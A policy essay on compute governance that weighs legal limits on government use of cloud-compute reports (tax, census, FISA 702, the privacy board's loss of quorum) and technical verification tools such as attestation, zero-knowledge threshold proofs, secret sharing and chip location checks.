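Under a rule modeled on these cases, a government could require identity checks on all customers but not the comprehensive usage logs that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes. Deleting the logs quickly might not make the requirement lawful, because in 2022 the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks.

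The cases don't bind compute providers directly. They interpret a law on electronic communications that doesn't cover most chip rentals, and the rights at issue in them mainly protect individuals. The Court held in *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) that a company can claim data-protection rights only if its name identifies a person.

Governments have also found ways around the rulings. In 2021 France's highest administrative court ruled that the threat to national security justified continued general data retention, subject to regular review. The government has renewed the order since, so an exception for emergencies can last for years. In a 2022 Irish case, the Court of Justice held that police may not use data kept for national security to investigate other crimes, even serious ones. Graham Dwyer, who had brought the case after phone records helped convict him of murder, still lost his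 final appeal in Ireland two years later.

### Restricting what officials may do with the data

A ban on using compute reports for purposes other than safety regulation would make it harder for other agencies to use them against critics. The safety regulator would lose almost nothing, but immigration, tax and trade officials would lose a source of leads.

The strictest American model is the census law, which allows the Census Bureau to use individual responses only for statistics. An employee who discloses a response faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed another agency to demand a paper company's own copies of its census reports, and Congress protected such copies the next year. A law on monitoring cloud computing would need the same provision, or an agency denied the regulator's reports could ask the provider for its copies.

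Congress suspended the census confidentiality law during the Second World War, but the law has had a good record since. A compute regulator can't copy it completely, because the Census Bureau never has to act against anyone because of an answer, while a compute regulator may have to investigate a start-up by name.

Tax law is a closer model because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also uses its files for enforcement. Until 1976 the President could decide by executive order which other agencies saw tax returns. After Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax information against his opponents, Congress banned disclosure except under listed exceptions. Prosecutors investigating nontax crimes generally need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer filed. The exception for addresses, which immigration officials used in 2025, requires only a written request. Courts enforced that exception's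 limits only after the IRS had shared the addresses.

In 1997 Congress made it a crime for tax employees to browse returns without authorization. The next year it prohibited the President, the Vice President, their staff and most cabinet members from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. A similar rule for compute would bar a White House official from requesting an inspection of the start-up halfway through its training run. No well-known prosecution has resulted from the 1998 rule, perhaps because officials obey it or because violations are hard to detect. Criminal penalties did not stop Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, from leaking the tax records of President Trump and thousands of wealthy Americans. He was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024.

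The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 is a weaker model. Congress passed it after the Supreme Court refused in *Miller* to protect bank records. To pass a customer's bank records to another agency, a federal agency must certify in writing that they are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry, and it must normally tell the customer within 14 days. But the Act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it would not protect the start-up, which is a corporation. It also exempts reports required by other federal laws, including banks' reports of cash transactions, and has special procedures for intelligence agencies.

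The Privacy Act of 1974, the general law on federal agencies' files, covers only US citizens and permanent residents. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, calls for wider coverage and independent oversight. A compute statute would have to protect companies and foreign customers expressly, since they are most of those it would affect. It should also omit the "national interest" exceptions found in the export and defense-production laws, or require a judge to approve their use. Otherwise officials could lift the restriction whenever it was inconvenient.

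### Court orders and notice

A statute could require a warrant for the start-up's training data, code and weights, whatever courts decide about the Fourth Amendment. Judges often approve warrants within minutes, so this would not delay the regulator much, but quick approval also limits the protection a warrant gives. For ordinary records, the statute could let a company object before penalties begin, a right hotels won in *Patel*. This would discourage demands made to harass the company, but would occasionally cause delay.

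Officials may also search records the government already holds. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports disagreement over whether agencies need a warrant to search communications collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. The Second Circuit in 2019 and a federal trial judge in New York in December 2024 gave some support to a warrant requirement, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has rejected the argument for one. A compute statute could settle the question for its own database by requiring a judge to approve any search unrelated to the reporting rule. Requests for approval would be rare because the database would cover only a few dozen companies.

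Notice lets a customer challenge a demand before the provider complies. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984) that the Constitution does not require an agency to tell the target of an investigation when it subpoenas someone else's records, so a right to that notice has to come from a statute. The Right to Financial Privacy Act generally gives bank customers 10 days to object after an agency delivers notice, or 14 if it mails the notice. Notice is especially useful against targeting. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, withdrew its demands for critics' names when users went to court.

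A guilty customer that receives notice might delete its model or move it abroad. Courts can prevent this by delaying notice, but delays tend to grow. Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, saying that it had received almost 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months and that about two-thirds had no end date. The next year the department told prosecutors to seek orders of a year or less in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit. An internal policy is easy to reverse, so a compute statute should set the limit itself and require a judge to approve any extension. Routine reports need no secrecy, because a customer that passes a published threshold already knows it has to appear on the list.

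### Deletion, records of access and expiry dates

Deletion deadlines can hinder legitimate enforcement, as they have with gun background checks. Since 2004 Congress has required the FBI to destroy identifying information on approved buyers within 24 hours. Before the change, the Government Accountability Office studied a six-month period in which the FBI kept these records for up to 90 days. The FBI used them to start retrieving 235 guns from people who should not have been able to buy them. With next-day deletion, it could not have started 228 of those retrievals.

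A compute regulator would face the same problem if it wanted to trace a model released a year after training. It could delete its own reports after a few months if providers had to keep invoices for two years, as the January 2024 draft would have required. Officials would then have less data to search or leak, and could still use the invoices to trace the model.

Access logs make suspicionless searches riskier for the person searching, if someone reviews the logs. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell sharply as it tightened its rules, but the count left out agents' use of a filter. A compute statute should therefore require a record whenever anyone views a customer's entry, whatever tool they use. Public statistics would help outsiders notice a sudden rise in searches, although figures about only 15 companies might reveal the companies' identities.

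A right to sue gives officials a financial reason to obey. A taxpayer can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, so the 42,695 addresses that the IRS matched improperly could cost the government about $43 million, though it has a defense if it misread the law in good faith. A thousand dollars would mean little to the start-up, so a compute statute should cover a company's actual losses. A customer that never learns of a disclosure also cannot sue over it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to do so.

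An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider the whole scheme. When Section 702 was about to expire in April 2026, the House passed a three-year renewal with new oversight and criminal penalties but no warrant requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, and after two short extensions the law lapsed in June, though surveillance continues under existing orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

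In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*). Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects to attaching a renewal to the annual defense bill, because the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program instead. The expiry date gave reformers leverage, but collection didn't end that day. A compute statute could require that reporting stop on the expiry date and that the agency then delete what it holds.

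### The privacy board that lost its quorum

Many of these rules depend on an auditor who can see secret files. For surveillance, Congress assigned that job to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In 2014 the board reported finding no case in which the NSA's bulk phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk program the next year.

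On January 21, 2025, the White House told Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to resign within two days or lose their positions (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). They refused, and President Trump fired them. The chair was also leaving, which left only one member, Republican Beth Williams. The Record reports that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

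A trial judge ordered the two members reinstated in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) suspended that ruling on July 1. The appeals court thought the government would probably win because the board's statute does not clearly limit the President's power to remove members. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission.

In that decision, *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), the Court held 6–3 that Congress cannot protect the trade commissioners from dismissal, because they exercise executive power. The oversight board's fired members could argue that their case differs, because the board studies and advises but does not regulate private companies or sue them. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with them. Even if they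 win, the board might lack a quorum. Under the trial judge's order, Felten could serve only until January 2026, so LeBlanc's return would leave the board with two members.

PCLOB still publishes staff reports. Critics dismissed its April 2026 report on Section 702 as the work of one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), while a spokesperson said the staff had followed rules the full board adopted in 2024. The staff has also criticized the government, in a report that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacking in rigor and clarity, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Careful staff work can continue without a quorum, but nobody can start a new investigation if officials begin to misuse a new kind of data.

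Compute reports might fall outside the board's remit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* describes the board's task as reviewing counterterrorism measures, so Congress would have to expressly add compute data to that remit.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could limit presidential control by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. Such a rule might restrain the agency that collects compute data, but it can also weaken a watchdog, because a President can prevent the watchdog from acting by dismissing members and not replacing them. Congress could instead let any single member of the watchdog open an inquiry, or assign the audit to the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress and whose head the President cannot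 fire. Neither a single member nor the Office could order an agency to stop, so decisions about access to sensitive data would still be safer with federal judges.

### How much the regulator gives up

Lu's trade-off is real for some of these safeguards and weak for others.

| Safeguard | Misuse it mainly limits | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | All five kinds, for customers below it | Small dangerous models and split jobs |
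| Closed list of objective data | Over-reporting; leaks of trade secrets | Clues to what a model is for |
| Large direct customers only | Searches and reuse of data about end users | The real user behind a reseller, unless resellers report too |
| Records kept by the provider | Searches without suspicion; reuse; leaks from government | Early warning of unknown developers |
| Ban on other uses | Reuse; targeting by other agencies | Almost nothing |
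| Court orders and review of demands | Targeting; searches without suspicion | Some time |
| Notice to customers | Targeting | Surprise, unless a judge delays notice |
| Deletion dates | Reuse; leaks | The ability to trace older models |
| Access logs, audits and statistics | Searches without suspicion; leaks by insiders | Staff time |
| Right to sue | Reuse; leaks by officials | Money, if it breaks the rules |
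| Expiry date | All five, if the data expires too | Certainty that the scheme will continue |

The limits on collection and the deletion dates reduce the information the regulator has. Most of the other limits restrict what officials do with information they already have. A ban on giving the start-up's report to immigration officers does not make the report less useful for finding large training runs. The ban may even help, because a company that trusts the regulator has less reason to split its job or rent computing abroad.

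Collecting more data can also make a scheme less useful if officials have to read through a classifier's false alarms. A high threshold and a closed list would remove most of the irrelevant reports.

Lu is more concerned that the facts easiest to measure may not be the ones most closely related to danger. The closed list leaves out clues to a model's purpose, but a provider could seldom supply them reliably, and the regulator could ask the developer instead. If officials had good reason to think the start-up was lying about its model, they would need a court order for the content itself. They would have to direct that order to the start-up if it used confidential computing and held its own keys.

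## Technical ways to check compliance while revealing less

Legal limits on compute reports work only while officials obey them and lawmakers leave them in place. Technical tools can limit what the regulator receives in the first place, by letting a provider or customer prove one fact without handing over the underlying records. For example, the regulator might learn that a start-up's job passed 10^25 FLOP without seeing the invoice.

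| Tool | What goes in | What the regulator learns | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A chip's secret key and a fingerprint of its software | Which hardware and software are running | The chip maker |
| Threshold proof | Usage readings in sealed form | Whether a total is above or below a set figure | Whoever takes the readings |
| Private matching | A customer list and a restricted list | Which names are on both | Whoever writes the restricted list |
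| Noisy aggregate | Many customers' usage | An approximate total | Whoever adds the noise |
| Split keys | Encrypted detailed records | Nothing, until enough key holders agree | Most of the key holders |
| On-chip records | Counts made inside the chip | Total use, or more if the firmware allows it | The chip maker and whoever controls updates |
| Location check | The chip's signed replies to signals | Roughly where the chip is | The chip maker and the server operators |

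### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. When a machine starts, its hardware calculates and signs a fingerprint of the software it is loading. A remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with the one it expected. The whole exchange takes about 1.2 seconds on a machine with an Nvidia H200, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

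Attestation lets a machine prove which program it has loaded. A regulator could approve a small program that counts chip-hours, then use attestation to confirm that the start-up's machines had loaded it unaltered. The regulator would get the count without seeing the training data or code. But someone would still have to read the program to check what it does, and attestation covers only the machines that take part. If the start-up rented another 5,000 chips elsewhere, attestation on the first 10,000 would not reveal them.

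The protection also slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured inference slowed by about 1 to 3 percent. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. At that rate, the start-up's 90-day job would take 10 to 13 days longer. But the start-up would need 1,250 such machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines.

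The H100s in the running example are less well protected than the B200. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that an H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other chips, so H100s working together must send protected traffic through the main processor. Confidential mode on the B200 turns off some detailed timing and profiling tools so that secrets don't leak through them. The mode does not raise energy use, so estimates based on power readings would still work.

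Attestation fails if someone breaks into the protected area or obtains a signing key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites several attacks from 2024 and 2025 that broke AMD's version of confidential computing. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, whose keys could be used to sign a false statement.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested a check that needs no manufacturer's key. Their program measured small differences in how long the parts of a rented chip take to reach its memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished two chips perfectly, though they were different products. This method can detect that a provider has swapped one chip for another, but it can't show what software the chip is running.

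### Proving that a total is above a threshold

To make a threshold proof, the provider first creates a cryptographic commitment to each usage reading. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the number and keeps the provider from changing it later. The provider then gives the regulator a zero-knowledge proof about the hidden numbers. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), such a proof shows an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it or making the auditor repeat the calculation.

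A common form of commitment is

C = g^T × h^r

where T is the reading, r is a random number that the provider keeps secret, and g and h are public. The arithmetic wraps around at a huge prime number, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. For any T, some value of r would produce the same C, so C alone reveals nothing about the reading. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of 90 daily commitments is a commitment to the 90-day total.

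Suppose the provider counts in units of 10^20 FLOP. The start-up's total of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 310,000 units, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 100,000 units. Dividing the combined commitment by g^100,000 gives a commitment to the difference, 210,000. The provider must then prove that this difference is not negative. It commits to each binary digit of the difference separately, proves that every digit is 0 or 1, and proves that the digits together make up the committed difference. Thirty digits are enough for any job up to 10^29 FLOP. If the total were below the threshold, the provider could not complete the proof, because the negative difference would wrap around to an enormous number that does not fit in 30 digits.

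The regulator learns only that the total is at least 10^25. The cryptocurrency Monero has used proofs like this since 2017 to hide payment amounts, and modern versions take up less than a kilobyte.

Proving that a training run itself followed the rules costs far more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says the proof has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update in every step. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than inference. Even inference proofs are not ready for frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that they cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable, and found that none of four vendors offered them. Fine-tuning is a more realistic starting point when only a small part of the model changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) designs a proof that reveals only fingerprints,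 budgets and whether the training complied with a policy.

A threshold proof takes less computation because it covers only a sum, but for the same reason it can't show that the readings are true, and it will still pass if the provider commits to a false one. To guard against this, the regulator could require readings from attested meters, or have an auditor open a random sample of commitments and compare the readings with electricity bills.

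Commitments could also help when a customer splits its job to stay below the threshold. If the start-up used four providers, the regulator could multiply their four commitments together to get a commitment to the total. The start-up knows its own usage, so it could get the four secret random numbers from its providers and prove whether the total passed 10^25. No provider would see another's figure, but the regulator would still need identity data to know that the four accounts belonged to one customer.

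### Why the questions need rationing

A regulator that can choose its own thresholds can learn much more than one bit. If it knows that the start-up's total is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, it can halve the remaining range with each question by asking whether the total is above the midpoint.

| Question | Threshold | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^25 | Below | 1 to 5.5 × 10^25 |
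| 2 | 3.25 × 10^25 | Below | 1 to 3.25 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.13 × 10^25 | Above | 2.13 to 3.25 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.69 × 10^25 | Above | 2.69 to 3.25 × 10^25 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 3.101 × 10^25 | Below | 3.092 to 3.101 × 10^25 |

Each answer halves the range of possible totals, so ten answers narrow it by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The regulator then knows the committed total to within about 0.3 percent, which reveals nearly as much as the exact figure.

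Fixing the threshold only partly solves the problem. If the provider answered the question about 10^25 every day, the answer would change after about 29 days. The regulator could then calculate the start-up's average speed and estimate how many chips it was renting. A statute should fix the dates as well as the thresholds, perhaps allowing one answer per customer each quarter. The provider should also keep a record of every question.

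### Matching customers against a secret list

A provider can check its customers against a public sanctions list on its own. Private matching is useful when an agency has a confidential list, such as one of suspected front companies, and neither side wants to show the other its names. Exchanging scrambled names would not keep them secret, because the agency could scramble the name of every company it knows in the same way and look for matches.

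One method lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists while keeping the other names hidden. Each party converts its names to numbers and raises them to a secret power. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Since (x^a)^b equals (x^b)^a, a name on both lists ends up as the same number. The technique is mature enough that Google has used a version of it since 2019 to check whether consumers' passwords appear in collections of stolen ones.

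Exact matching fails when a company spells its name differently or uses a subsidiary to hide its identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends searching corporate filings for concealed owners, which private matching can't do by itself.

The secrecy also makes misuse of the list hard to detect. The provider can't see whether the agency has added its own critics, and an agency that listed every technology company in the country would learn who most of the provider's customers are. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to match users' photos against known child abuse images. Apple said it would use only images that organizations in at least two countries had listed, but critics feared that governments would demand other images, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. For compute, a judge could approve the restricted list and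 limit its length before any matching.

### Totals for a group of customers

A provider could report only its customers' combined usage, but a total for five customers hides little. Suppose the total rises from 6 × 10^25 FLOP in one quarter to 9.1 × 10^25 in the next because the start-up joins while the other four customers' usage stays the same. Anyone who knows this can subtract to find that the start-up used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Any four customers could also pool their figures and subtract them from the total to find the fifth's usage exactly.

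Adding a random number to the total makes subtraction less reliable. Differential privacy, the standard method, sets the amount of noise so that no single customer affects the published result very much. At a common setting, adding or removing one customer changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. If no customer can exceed 10^26 FLOP, this requires noise of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Five customers averaging 3 × 10^25 FLOP total 1.5 × 10^26, so the noise would typically be almost as large as the total. With 5,000 such customers, it would be about 0.1 percent of the total.

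The Census Bureau protects tables from the 2020 census in this way. A compute regulator could use the method to publish statistics on a large industry, but it would not help the regulator supervise 15 frontier developers. The protection also weakens with each release. After the regulator publishes 12 monthly totals at the same setting, the factor of 2.7 could grow to more than 160,000.

### Keys that several bodies must combine

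Investigators sometimes need detailed records. A provider could encrypt them and divide the key among five bodies, any three of which could open a record together.

The method dates from 1979 and uses a curve. In the curve y = 7 + 2x + 3x², for example, the key is 7, the height at x = 0. The five bodies receive one point each, (1, 12), (2, 23), (3, 40), (4, 63) and (5, 92). Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore the key. Two are not enough, because a curve of this type can pass through both points whatever the key is. Real systems use enormous numbers and the same clock arithmetic as commitments.

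The choice of key holders matters more than the mathematics. If a regulator, a federal court, a congressional auditor, a university and a civil liberties group each hold a key, three of them will rarely agree to open the start-up's records without a good reason. But if the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and an inspector general hold three of the keys, the President can replace the officials who control them. A single administration could then open every record, and the other two holders might never know. A law could also force private holders to surrender their keys.

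Holders can also lose their keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its own election, because the system needed all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his. If any three of five keys were enough, the system would still work after two were lost. Each record should have a separate key, so that agreeing to open one record doesn't open the rest. Once a record is open, encryption can't stop an official from copying it.

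### Usage records inside the chip

The meters described so far run as software on a machine that the provider or customer manages. With an on-chip record, the chip itself would count its operations or hours of use, sign the count, and report only the total.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could enforce many kinds of rules in this way, with physical protection to prevent key extraction. These devices are still only designs. Current chips have usage counters, but a determined owner might install an older version of the chip's built-in software, or firmware, to bring back a flaw the manufacturer has fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against this may not be secure enough and suggests that regulators may need new chips.

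A simpler system, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is already in use. According to Nvidia, a small program on each machine sends readings to the company's cloud service, which also checks the chips through remote attestation. The readings can include performance, temperature and power use, so they can reveal much more than a single total. Customers therefore have to trust Nvidia with these readings as well as with the chips' keys.

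### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, since a round trip from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip signs its answer with a built-in key to prove its identity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several servers can narrow the location further.

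Alpay and Alpay used 168 internet measurement points to place a rented B200 chip within 44 kilometers of the data center its provider had named. In another test, with 30 landmarks, they could not rule out that a chip supposedly in Sofia was in Reykjavik. The method's accuracy depends on having servers near the chip.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by a policy institute, found that a software-only version of this method would be feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the yearly server budget would pay for 100 to 500 servers, but that a demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers instead.

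The check can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because its owner can delay its answers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also use fast private fiber to make a chip seem closer. This would fool a system that assumes ordinary internet routes, but not one that uses the formula above, which already assumes a straight fiber line. An owner who extracted the chip's key could put a small device in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. The check also can't find a chip while it is still in a box, which is when a smuggler would move it.

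*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. The report also finds the checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and would supplement them with a small number of inspections. Inspections also have weaknesses. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 American indictment alleges that smugglers sent servers to China, then put copied serial-number labels on dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

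Whoever runs the servers could build a register of where every chip is. CSET would have a certified third party run them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a more private version, in which the chip contacts the server without identifying itself, estimates its own location, and reports only that it is in an allowed area. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines confirm that their usual neighbors are still nearby. This can show that the group is still together without revealing where it is.

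### The Clipper chip and the fear of backdoors

Opponents of chip mechanisms often cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Each call carried an extra field that let the government recover the call's key. Two executive agencies each held half of every chip's master key, so the Clinton administration controlled both halves.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in Clipper. A user could forge the extra field, usually in under an hour, and keep the encryption while locking the government out. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor, which is nearly the opposite of what Blaze showed. A chip mechanism can therefore fail to stop the people it is meant to catch while everyone else bears its risks. Only one commercial phone ever used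 Clipper.

O'Grady fears that hackers could exploit a location mechanism to find chips in military or hospital systems, or even disable them. Nvidia has made a similar argument against remote shutdown, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company also has a commercial concern, since foreign customers might buy from a Chinese competitor if they thought the American government could track or disable their chips.

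In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that a location check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It says the check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles but could not read its data, change its performance or turn it off. Manufacturers could add the check through a software update, whereas Clipper needed special hardware. Companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they had a problem to report. The group also notes that chip owners already collect far more revealing data, such as power readings.

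Industry's technical objections have become less convincing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where the chips are. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that its identity and location records are used in Commerce Department audits.

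A location check can work without giving anyone control over the chip, as supporters say. But CAIS Action Fund overstates the bill's protection when it says the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring one, so a manufacturer could still install one and a later law could require it. O'Grady points out that the Senate version also orders a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. Some advocates want that kind of control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes chips with built-in FLOP limits and expiring licenses, and remote shutdown of large clusters.

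Congress could reduce this risk by choosing a different way to check compliance. The March 2026 House version of the Chip Security Act, still under negotiation in November, would let Commerce accept periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would reveal nothing about an owner's computing and require no new firmware.

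None of these methods identifies the person using the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Officials would still need the data center's customer records to apply the November remote-access rule.

### What a new law or update could undo

These tools work best against leaks and reuse, since an agency can't lose or share records it never received. A threshold proof also gives a provider no reason to report vague suspicions, and split keys can keep an official from browsing detailed logs. The tools protect much less against targeting, because one answer confirming that the start-up has passed 10^25 FLOP could be enough to single it out for inspection.

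Cryptography also cannot stop a later Congress from expanding the monitoring. The same proof works at a threshold of 10^22 FLOP as well as at 10^25, so lawmakers could bring in thousands of smaller customers just by lowering the threshold. The provider still has the invoices and logs behind the proof, and a new law could order it to hand them over. If the provider deleted these records early, only recent ones would be exposed.

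A manufacturer can change an on-chip mechanism without a new law. Chips accept new firmware if it carries the manufacturer's signature, so an update could turn a meter that reports one total into one that reports every job, or add a way to shut the chip down. Nvidia first offered its monitoring software as an optional service, then made it compulsory for some customers without an act of Congress.

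Attestation would help a customer notice such a change, because new firmware has a different fingerprint. The start-up could then withhold its keys until someone it trusted had examined the update. A public register of all approved firmware would make a secret version easier to detect. But attestation fails if the government can compel the manufacturer to sign a false statement. Even if the start-up notices a change, it can't easily move a job running on 10,000 chips elsewhere halfway through training. Measures that block the reinstallation of old firmware would also keep owners from returning to a less intrusive version.
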